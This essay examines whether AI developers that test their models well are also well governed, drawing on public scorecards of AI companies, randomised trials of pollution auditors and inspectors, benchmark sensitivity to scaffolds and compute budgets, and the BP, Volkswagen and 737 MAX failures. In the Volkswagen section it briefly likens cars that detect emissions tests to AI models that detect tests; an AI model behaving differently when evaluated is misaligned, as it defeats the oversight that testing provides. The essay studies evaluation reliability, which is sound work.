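Hospital process scores are more like a check on whether a developer ran every test its safety framework requires. They show whether staff took a step, but little about how well they did it. A developer could run all the required biology tests and score perfectly on such a check, but put so little effort into eliciting the model's capabilities that the results were meaningless.

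Workplace injuries are the outcome least relevant to whether AI models are safe. They harm the people making the product, and the precautions against them, such as guards on machines, may have nothing to do with whether the product is safe. At the nuclear plants, the worker accident rate was the only one of the 11 measures that had no significant correlation with the overall culture score in either year. The certification studies are still useful for showing how selection works, but their 14% and 20% figures shouldn't be applied to AI models.

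A direct study of AI developers would also have a very small sample. Morrow and colleagues describe earlier research on 13 offshore oil and gas installations, in which those with a better safety climate tended to have fewer accidents, but no result was statistically significant. METR's comparison of frontier safety frameworks covered twelve developers. With twelve companies, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant, and an observed correlation of 0.3 could reflect a true value anywhere from −0.33 to 0.75. Researchers would need about 85 developers to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3.

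## Public ratings of AI developers

There are too few frontier AI developers for a large-sample study, but several groups grade them, and some grade testing and governance separately. These grades are the closest thing to a direct test of whether developers that evaluate their models well are also well run.

### Who grades the developers, and on what

The broadest scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and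 averaged them. Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, a C+, and three companies failed.

The index's Risk Assessment domain is a fair attempt at grading evaluation quality. Its six indicators cover tests for dangerous abilities, elicitation, uplift trials, outside review of the developer's tests, outside testing before release, and rewards for reporting weaknesses. The Governance and Accountability domain is narrower than its name suggests. One of its four indicators covers the company's legal structure and mandate, and the other three cover whistleblowing. No indicator in the index is devoted to change approval or version records, which would show whether process controls work.

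*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve companies only on what they had written in their frontier safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk management nonprofit, took 65 criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each company from 0% to 100% on each one. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best passage on each criterion from all twelve companies would have scored only 54%.

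The third scorecard, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), measures openness with 100 yes-or-no questions about what 13 companies disclose, from the sources of their training data to whether they have a whistleblower policy. The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14.

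### Comparing ranks on testing and governance

The Future of Life Institute published grades for testing and governance in one table, so readers can check whether the companies rank in the same order on both. Below, companies with the same grade share the average of the ranks they occupy.

| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Rank | Governance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | 2 | B | 1 |
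| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | 2 | C | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | 2 | C− | 3 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 4 | D+ | 4 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | 7.5 | F | 7.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | 7.5 | D− | 5 |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | 5 | F | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 7.5 | F | 7.5 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 7.5 | F | 7.5 |

The average rank is 5. Subtracting 5 from every rank, multiplying each company's two results together and adding up the products gives 46.75. The squares of the results add up to 53 for risk assessment and 55 for governance. The rank correlation is therefore:

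46.75 / √(53 × 55) = 0.87

This correlation is far higher than the 0.3 or so typical of research on safety culture. Taken at face value, it means developers with better testing also have better governance.

Nine companies are too few to establish much. The usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.87 with that sample size runs from about 0.5 to 0.97, and even that assumes the companies are a random sample, which they aren't.

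The larger problem is that nearly all of the correlation comes from the gap between two groups of companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta rank above the other five on both measures, and the correlation would still average 0.75 if the order within each group were random. The rankings within each group provide very little evidence either way. The top three companies have the same risk assessment grade, so it's impossible to tell from their grades whether the best governed of them is also the best at testing. The institute does say that OpenAI narrowly leads on testing, while Anthropic leads on governance. Among the bottom five, the correlation is slightly negative (−0.25) because xAI did a little better on testing and Alibaba Cloud did a little better on governance.

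The table supports a crude use of evaluations. A company with almost no testing to show probably has little governance to show either. But the table doesn't help someone choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, the sort of comparison people usually want to make.

Stelling and colleagues also scored governance and three other parts of each framework, but the correlations between their scores are much weaker. Across the twelve companies, the governance score has a rank correlation of 0.34 with the score for identifying risks, 0.27 with the score for analysing them and 0.66 with the score for treating them. Only the last is above the threshold for statistical significance, which is about 0.58 for twelve companies, and testing three correlations makes it more likely that one would pass by chance. These scores also do not measure testing. The score for analysing risks, for instance, depends on whether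 a framework sets out how much risk the company will accept and what thresholds it will use.

The two scorecards also rank companies differently on governance. Google DeepMind comes third in the institute's table, but in the framework assessment it scores 12%, the lowest of the five companies that appear in both, behind Meta and xAI. Both results could be right, because the institute's panel looked mainly at whistleblowing, whereas Stelling and colleagues looked for written rules on who decides, who audits and what the board oversees.

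### Why the grades might agree for the wrong reasons

For at least three reasons, the index could show a high correlation between testing and governance even if the two were unrelated inside these companies.

First, some of the same people may have given both grades. A panellist who admires a company's biology tests may grade its whistleblowing policy more generously. Not every panellist graded every domain, which limits this effect. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the panellists agreed or how much their opinion of a company in one domain influenced their grades in others.

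The panel also drew both grades from the same pool of evidence, most of which the companies wrote themselves. The Future of Life Institute sent the companies a survey to fill gaps in the public record, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. Those five companies also have the highest overall scores, although Z.ai, in fifth place, finished only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud. xAI didn't answer, for the first time since the first edition, and fell from fourth place to seventh. Answering gives the panel more to credit, and taking part in the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators, though companies that take safety seriously may also be more likely to answer.

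Finally, the index rewards disclosure directly. The elicitation indicator, for example, covers how openly a company describes its elicitation methods, and one of the whistleblowing indicators covers how much of the policy is public. A company that does good work but doesn't disclose it will do badly in both domains. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some panellists found "not much to evaluate" on governance, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. All three got an F for governance, as they did for risk assessment, for much the same reason.

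A rough check using the institute's table suggests that openness could explain nearly all of the correlation between risk assessment and governance scores. The table's Information Sharing domain, which covers disclosure, voluntary commitments and positions on regulation, has a rank correlation of 0.92 with risk assessment and 0.93 with governance. If information sharing were the only thing connecting those two domains, their correlation would be about 0.92 × 0.93, or 0.85. The actual figure is 0.87, only slightly higher.

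Nine companies are too few to tell whether disclosure or something else explains this result. Any column with the same gap between the leaders and the rest would produce a similar result. Openness may itself be a sign of a healthy organisation. Size could also matter, since a company that can afford a large testing team can probably afford lawyers to write a whistleblowing policy.

Agreement between scorecards is also weak evidence that their ratings are accurate, because scorecards can share sources. The institute's own panel did the grading, but SaferAI supplied both the indicators for safety frameworks and the underlying evidence.

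### How the raters answer these objections

The raters acknowledge most of these problems. The Future of Life Institute says that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume that official reports are true. It also accepts that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that relying on documents may lead it to undervalue safety culture. It chose panellists without conflicts of interest and asked them to grade companies against fixed standards instead of ranking them against each other. It also gave panellists a summary of Chinese regulation so that they wouldn't judge Chinese companies purely by Western habits of publishing voluntary policies.

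Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the index didn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral makes open models, which anyone can download and modify, so the complaint is reasonable for some indicators, such as those on monitoring use. But it is a poor excuse for having no published framework, especially since Mistral promised one at the AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said staff had contacted the company many times about the survey without getting a reply.

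Stelling and colleagues published their 780 scores rather than keeping them confidential, and gave a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for each, so anyone who disagrees can see exactly where. They also disclosed that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. They answer the objection that a company may do more than it writes down by saying that their criteria cover things a company ought to put in writing. This is a good answer if the aim is to hold companies to account, because nobody can enforce an unwritten promise, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what happens inside the company. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that, without independent audits, outsiders can't tell how careful a company is from how detailed its framework is.

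Their scores are also limited because a framework gets credit for describing a process whether or not the process is any good. A company could set its danger thresholds far too high and still score well for having them.

The Transparency Index has the most rigorous scoring. Two researchers marked every item separately and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 marks. This is well above the nearly 60% agreement expected from random marking, which is high because most of the initial marks were "no". Each company could then respond, and these exchanges raised scores by an average of 9.7 points, about a quarter of the final average. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend a good deal on how much effort a company puts into the process. One member of the team took a job at Google in October 2025. The paper discloses this, along with a colleague's review of that person's contributions.

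In 2025, 30% of the companies that Stanford CRFM contacted for its transparency index agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before, according to the project's own summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The average score also fell, from 58 to 41, but the researchers had replaced 55 of the 100 questions and made others stricter, so it's unclear how much of the fall reflects a drop in transparency.

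Rankings have also changed a lot. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. The new questions explain some of this, but an organisation's quality probably doesn't change that fast, so a company's transparency ranking is doubtful evidence of its quality.

### What developers leave out of their reports

Since the grades depend so heavily on published documents, it matters what the documents contain. Wan and colleagues looked at the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. System cards have grown since then, so some of these counts are probably out of date:

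| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of ability tests | 12 |
| Risk thresholds | 7 |
| Outside parties hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, at the time of release | 4 |
| How well its safeguards worked | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its ability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its risk tests | 1 |
| Overlap between training data and ability tests | 0 |

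The first and fourth rows differ because a high score on a coding test helps to sell a model, while a published risk can be cited in a lawsuit. The last row is more worrying for anyone relying on scores, because it means readers can't check whether test questions leaked into the training data.

Six of the 13 companies, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, had no public protocol for labelling and retiring model versions, which makes it harder for outsiders to match test results to the model on sale.

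More recently, the Future of Life Institute's panel found that none of the companies had run uplift trials on the flagship models covered by the index, and almost none had its safety evaluations independently reviewed. Google DeepMind and OpenAI paid their outside testers. Other companies disclosed little about whether their testers were independent or free to publish. In this year's survey, the institute asked specifically about outside testers' financial and governance ties to the developer, which should make later editions more useful on this point.

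OpenAI was the only company to disclose how outside testing fitted with its internal use of a model. It said that outside testers finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. That is unflattering, but rivals that disclosed nothing may have done the same or worse. Marking OpenAI down for its answer would encourage other companies to stay silent.

### Strong frameworks and missing reports

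xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, a shorter relative of the system card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues add that an earlier draft of the framework had contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, and that Grok 4's results on cyber tests were above them. The final version, published in August, left the thresholds out.

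xAI's framework scored 16% overall, close to the median of the twelve, and came second only to Meta's for working out in advance how the company's models might lead to a catastrophe. Neither company was among the four that Wan and colleagues credited with reporting risk tests at release. Google was also missing from the four, although Google DeepMind's framework was the only one to cover all the kinds of risk that Stelling and colleagues looked for. Of the six companies in both studies, only Anthropic and OpenAI reported their risk tests on time, and they also had the two highest framework scores. This is weak evidence that frameworks are informative. It doesn't show that the other four companies broke a promise, because at least one of the frameworks, xAI's, was finalised after the model in question came out.

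Whistleblowing shows the same gap between policy and conduct. The Future of Life Institute's panel thought Meta's written policy was reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising it. The panel also found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud fell short of their policies. These findings rest on press reports and allegations, so they will miss any company where staff have kept quiet.

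Six other companies that had promised a safety framework at the Seoul summit, including Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu), had not published one when Stelling and colleagues made their assessment.

California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it's unclear what counts as a violation. The penalty encourages companies to follow their frameworks, but also to commit to less in them. A developer can avoid the risk of breaking a promise to pause at a stated threshold by writing only that it "may consider" pausing. Stelling and colleagues give such vague wording a lower score, which encourages developers to be specific, though losing a few points matters little compared with a fine. If developers respond to the penalty by making their frameworks vaguer, public documents will become a worse guide to how the companies are run, and raters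 will depend more on assessors with inside access.

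## Experiments on inspectors, auditors and testers

Ratings can't show whether good governance produces good testing, because the companies differ in too many other ways. An experimenter can avoid this problem by varying one arrangement at random and keeping the rest the same. Nobody has done this with AI developers, but researchers have done it with pollution auditors, forensic psychologists and food inspectors, and others have given one AI model several versions of the same test.

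### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the most polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The factory chose the auditor and paid the fee, which averaged about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Regulators, auditors and factories all told researchers that the reports were unreliable, even though auditors could lose their licence for false reports and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

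In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year trial they ran with the state's pollution regulator at 473 plants. They randomly assigned 233 plants to new audit terms and left the other 240 on the existing ones. Under the new terms, they assigned each plant an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Engineers from independent colleges also made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

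Near the end of the second year, the engineers repeated readings at plants in both groups:

| | Ordinary terms | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the engineers | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | 5.4% |

The new terms therefore removed about four-fifths of the false reports. The ordinary auditors' false readings were fairly inconspicuous because they tended to fall just inside the limit. For dust from boiler chimneys, these auditors reported 73% of readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the engineers found only 19% in that range.

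False reporting on this scale makes an audit very weak evidence. The ordinary auditors passed about 65% of dirty readings (28.8 out of 44.3). Even if they also passed every clean reading, a pass was at most 1.5 times as likely for a clean reading as for a dirty one. Under the new terms, auditors passed only about 14% of dirty readings, which raises this likelihood ratio to about 7 on the same assumption.

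Some audit firms worked under both sets of terms at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two sets of terms and found that readings at plants on the new terms were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance. The auditors evidently knew how to measure pollution and did so honestly when the terms rewarded honesty.

Factories on the new terms also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at control plants. Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant was just over. Part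 of the difference in pollution comes from a few extreme readings at control plants. Capping those readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

A lottery decided which plants in this trial got the more honest audits, so at the start those plants were no better managed than the rest. Their audits were more honest because of how the audits were set up, which suggests that honest testing is not a reliable sign of a well-run company.

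The researchers introduced the changes as a package and can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution at plants on the new terms jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus had an effect, but every auditor on those terms became eligible at the same time. Duflo and colleagues suspect that the changes depend on each other. An auditor could take a higher fee and still report false readings if nobody checked them, and checks alone would do little while auditors still won business through a reputation for leniency.

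### Inspections that change the workplace

An inspection can also make a workplace safer whether or not anyone outside reads the report. California's workplace safety regulator randomly selected firms in dangerous industries for inspection between 1996 and 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar firms that the regulator hadn't selected. Inspection reduced injuries by 9.4% (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%) and injury costs by 26%. The researchers found no sign of harm to employment, sales or the firms' survival.

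The study counted injuries using workers' compensation claims rather than the firms' own injury logs. Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress under the same title, explained that inspectors often find gaps in the logs and order firms to keep better ones. A firm's recorded injuries could therefore rise after an inspection even if the firm had become safer.

Levine told Congress that this study was a randomised trial, the "gold standard" of evidence. A Department of Labor review rates its causal evidence as only moderate, because the researchers didn't know which firms had been in the regulator's random draw and had to pick the comparison group by matching. The department has the better case, although the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections.

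A later trial used a lottery to choose which of 13,251 of the most hazardous workplaces in the United States to inspect. According to *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the trial's funder, Arnold Ventures, the chosen workplaces had 3% fewer serious injuries over four years, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). That figure understates the effect of an inspection, because inspectors never reached about a fifth of the chosen workplaces and visited about a quarter of the others within three years. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years.

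The effect is probably real but modest, and the inspectors who produced it had legal powers. An outside evaluator who can only write a report on an AI model might achieve less.

### Bias and disagreement without fraud

Honest experts may lean towards whoever hired them. This is a more realistic worry about AI testers than fabrication like that of the Gujarat auditors, which few people accuse them of. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* reports an experiment in which researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files for risk. The researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would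 give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time.

In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) report that the bias was stronger on the less standardised of the two scoring systems. There is much more room for this sort of bias in deciding whether an ambiguous result on a biology test crosses a risk threshold than in counting how many hacking exercises a model completes.

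Otzipka and Volbert's own experiment had a weaker result. They randomly assigned 159 psychologists and psychology students to be told that the defence, the prosecution side or the court had hired them to assess a witness. The groups' overall credibility ratings didn't differ significantly, but the defence group put more emphasis on evidence against the witness. A structured method for weighing rival explanations made no significant difference. The sample was smaller than planned and many participants were still students, so a modest bias in the ratings could have gone unnoticed. Still, readers of a system card should probably watch for the same pattern of a fair score with discussion that favours the client.

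Inspectors disagree even when none of them has a reason to favour a particular result. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) reports a trial at the health department for Seattle and the surrounding county. Half of the food safety inspectors, chosen at random, spent over four months visiting establishments in pairs, scoring them separately and then discussing their differences. Although both members of a pair saw identical conditions, they disagreed 60% of the time. In more than 28,000 inspections that staff carried out alone, those in the peer review group found 17% to 19% more violations than the other inspectors, and their results seemed to become more consistent.

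Of these trials, this one comes closest to testing a process control on the testers themselves. The kitchens hadn't become dirtier, so a higher count meant better inspection. Comparing inspectors' results without knowing how each was trained could therefore be quite misleading.

### One AI model, several scores

With AI models, experimenters can vary the test while keeping the model the same. A small flaw in the test can ruin a score. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, describes a question set whose instructions contained a placeholder showing where the answer should go. Four of ten models misread it, and some returned mostly blank answers. Removing the placeholder fixed the problem for all four. In another case, the grading program took the first answer letter in a model's explanation as its answer, which left the model's score 48 percentage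 points away from those of its peers.

A model's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that controls how the model plans, uses tools and checks its work. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 general-assistant questions, which involve tasks such as searching the web and reading files. One scaffold alternated between thinking and acting, another wrote a full plan first, and the third split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 by 28 points, but that of GPT-5.5 by only 6.

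The 28-point figure leaves out runs that crashed because of a software fault. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points, so a bug in the test setup could hide half of the effect. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which may explain some of the gap. Before collecting any data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but the results did not consistently show this.

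Testers also choose how much computing to allow. They usually measure it in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from UK AISI, gave six models far more than the usual allowance on five tests:

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
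|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied widely between models, and the mathematics test had only 12 problems. A bigger token budget doesn't always help. But on 71 hacking exercises, which matter more for safety, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. Those scores are lower bounds on what the models can do, and nobody knows how much higher they would have risen.

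McFadyen and colleagues found that, with large budgets, newer models generally solved harder problems than older ones and solved them more reliably. Testing this year's model with a budget that was adequate for last year's may therefore underestimate what it can do.

Letting models submit more than one answer also raised the share of expert-knowledge questions they eventually got right, by 25 percentage points if they were told whether each answer was correct and by 9 if they weren't. Whether a tester should allow repeated attempts with feedback depends on the danger being tested. It is realistic for hacking, because someone using a model to break into a network finds out at once whether an attack has worked, but someone who asks for a laboratory procedure may not find out for weeks.

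### A weak model or a weak test

Starace cites a comparison in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of software problems with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. If a safety framework set its threshold at 50% on that test, the same model would fall below or above it depending on how much elicitation the testers had done.

A low score on a dangerous-ability test can therefore result from a weak model or a weak test. Suppose a harmless model scores low 95% of the time on any test, while a dangerous one scores low 5% of the time on a thorough test and 60% of the time on a hasty one. A reader who starts at even odds and sees a low score should be 95% confident that the model is harmless if the test was thorough, but only 61% confident if it was hasty. A reader who thinks the two kinds of test are equally likely should be about 75% confident. High scores are much less ambiguous, because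 poor elicitation can't give a model an ability it lacks, though leaked answers or faulty grading can inflate a score.

Starace cites research covering 33 scaffolds in which the ranking of the models stayed stable while their absolute scores became harder to predict. A stable ranking is somewhat useful to a customer choosing between two models, but a safety threshold depends on the absolute score. Tests of behaviour may be less sensitive to the scaffold than tests of ability. In another study Starace cites, with 62,808 observations, the scaffold had only small effects on safety scores once the question format was held constant.

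Testers can reduce the ambiguity by plotting the score against the computing budget, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend, to see whether the score is still rising. A flat curve doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, since a poor scaffold can hold a model back at any budget. Testers can also run the same set-up on a model known to have the ability, and if that model fails, the test is too weak.

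All of this takes time and money, and a developer that wants to release a model has little commercial reason to keep testing after a reassuring score. The result can come out too low without anyone lying. Gujarat's auditors worked for fees that didn't cover the cost of the measurements, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio had four business days with one OpenAI model, although 20 are often necessary according to a voluntary standard.

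### The missing trial

Experiments in other fields show that testers' incentives can change their results, and experiments on AI models show that testers' effort can change scores. No experiment has randomly varied who pays AI testers and then measured how hard they work or what they find. No trial has assigned AI developers to different evaluators or forms of governance either, so this evidence doesn't show whether better governance would lead to better testing or safer models.

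The Gujarat result may not fully apply to AI evaluations. The plants were small or medium-sized, the audits were cheap, and both sides already regarded the system as broken. A second engineer could measure the same chimney within a couple of weeks and establish what the first should have reported. An AI evaluator can repeat a colleague's test, but no instrument measures a model's true danger. The plants also reduced their pollution under a regulator that could cut off their electricity. More honest tests of AI models might have much less effect if developers faced no consequences for poor results.

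There are too few frontier developers for a trial that randomises companies, but researchers could randomise the testers, as in the forensic experiment. They could give a hundred evaluators the same model and the same question about its abilities, telling half that the developer was paying them and the other half that a central fund was. They could then compare the hours each group spent and the scores it reported.

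## Accidents where test results and organisational quality diverged

After a disaster, official investigators can read a company's emails and question its staff, so they can compare the results that reassured managers and regulators with what people inside the company knew. Outsiders can rarely do this beforehand. Investigations of BP, Volkswagen and Boeing all found reassuring results alongside serious organisational failures, though the results were misleading in different ways.

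### Texas City: the wrong measure of safety

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a unit after maintenance and overfilled a 170-foot tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), the federal agency that investigated, the tower's gauge showed the liquid below nine feet and falling while the level was actually rising to 158 feet. The gauge's calibration relied on data sheets probably unchanged since 1975.

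The refinery's managers also judged safety mainly by a misleading measure, the recordable injury rate, which is the yearly number of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers. In July 2004 they told a visiting executive that the rate was the "best ever". The rate leaves out deaths, and three workers died at the refinery that year.

An injury rate is a sensible measure of everyday accidents such as falls. Explosions are too rare to affect it much, and preventing them depends on different work, such as maintaining gauges and relief valves. The oil industry calls this work process safety, after the chemical processes in a plant. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), funded by BP and chaired by former US Secretary of State James Baker, concluded that BP had mistaken better injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety. An AI developer would make the same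 mistake if it took a low rate of offensive answers as evidence that its model wouldn't help with a cyberattack.

BP had more relevant figures. Leaks and other escapes of material at Texas City rose from 399 in 2002 to 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. The rise could reflect better reporting, although the refinery warned in its 2005 safety plan that staff were not reporting every incident because they feared the consequences. The refinery completed 95% of its process safety actions in 2002 but 79% in 2004. The manager responsible said the completion rate had been falling since 2003, when the refinery stopped counting it towards bonuses. Overdue equipment inspections fell from 2,105 to 1,641 and then rose to 1,788.

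Bonuses still depended partly on the injury rate. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's full report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), describes a scheme in which cost targets determined half of the bonus and safety a tenth, and the injury rate was the only safety measure in 2003–04.

Many people at the refinery knew it was dangerous. In late 2004 its manager commissioned a survey to learn the "brutal facts" about safety there. The consultants surveyed 1,080 employees and reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". The manager accepted the findings and summarised them for supervisors on March 17, 2005, but added that the year's safety performance so far might be the best ever. The explosion happened six days later. BP's senior refining executives had considered intervening further, but a BP vice president told investigators that they held back because injury rates had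 improved. This is the best evidence that misreading the injury rates mattered, because it changed a decision.

After three serious incidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000, three BP safety engineers published an article warning that figures such as days off work are a poor guide to process safety. One of the engineers was the process safety manager at Texas City.

Records on the refinery's computers could have exposed the danger. Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, told a U.S. House of Representatives (2007) committee that 18 of 19 start-ups of the unit had involved abnormal levels and pressures. BP investigated none of them. Eighteen start-ups without a disaster are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a chance of disaster as high as 15% each time, so they did not show that the practice was safe.

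An assessor who read only the paperwork might have missed the refinery's safety problems, because supervisors signed off equipment checks that nobody had done, even though they knew the tower's gauge was faulty. The federal workplace safety regulator, OSHA, was no more likely to notice the problems, because it chose which sites to inspect largely by their injury rates. It had never carried out a comprehensive planned inspection of process safety at the refinery.

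The industry has since adopted better safety metrics, including a 2010 standard for reporting leaks and other warning signs. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025), 25 of the Board's 26 recommendations are closed. The remaining one is for OSHA to require companies to review the safety effects of organisational changes, including budget cuts. Changing what refineries measure has apparently been easier than putting checks on management decisions.

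### Volkswagen: the right measure under the wrong conditions

Emissions tests on Volkswagen's diesel cars measured the relevant pollutants, nitrogen oxides, but the cars' software could detect a test and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars met the standard in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the limit in normal driving. Yacobucci (2015), writing for the US Congressional Research Service, reports that Volkswagen admitted installing the software in nearly half a million cars.

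More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have helped, because a car designed to cheat passes them as reliably as a clean one. AI models that detect tests pose the same problem.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, started the project that exposed the gap because it wanted to show European lawmakers that low-emission diesels were feasible. It planned to use cars sold in the United States as examples. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), the West Virginia University engineers who did the testing, report that the award for the work was about $69,000. They fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on varied routes in California. They also drove one of the cars nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State, and tested two of the three in the California regulator's laboratory.

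WVU Today (2015), the university's news service, reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit on the road and another 5 to 20 times. These figures didn't prove that anyone had cheated, because hills, speed and weather all affect emissions, and road tests in Europe had already found unexpectedly high levels. According to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), another of the engineers, the team submitted its report in May 2014, and Volkswagen's engineers admitted the cheating to California's regulator in September 2015. Establishing the cause took nearly 16 months, even though the regulators had legal powers.

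Some people at Volkswagen must have known all along, since somebody had to write the software that cheated on the emissions tests. The emissions figures can't show how many knew or how senior they were. Good process controls might not have revealed the cheating, because version records and release approvals help a company build what it intends to build, and the cheating was deliberate. An inspector who didn't ask what the software was for could have found every approval in order.

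The obvious remedy, testing the cars in ordinary use, was inexpensive. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer is to let outsiders examine a random sample of real conversations, with suitable privacy protections, and compare the failure rate with the one in the system card.

### The 737 MAX: assumptions that reviewers didn't test

Boeing gave the 737 MAX engines that differed in size and position from those on earlier 737s. The US aviation regulator explains that Boeing then added software called MCAS to keep the aircraft's handling consistent with the older models (FAA, 2022). MCAS could push the nose down automatically. In October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed about twelve minutes after leaving Jakarta, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people. MCAS had acted on false readings from a single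 sensor, and it could reactivate after pilots had corrected it.

The FAA had approved the design in 2017, after delegating much of the checking to Boeing employees. Those employees had to judge a system whose safety depended partly on how pilots would react if it failed.

Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted nose-down movement and follow a standard procedure to stop it. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced this movement but not the sensor failure that could cause it, which also sets off several warnings. The tests therefore left out much of what made the emergency hard for the crews in both accidents, who had to make sense of these warnings while fighting to keep the nose up.

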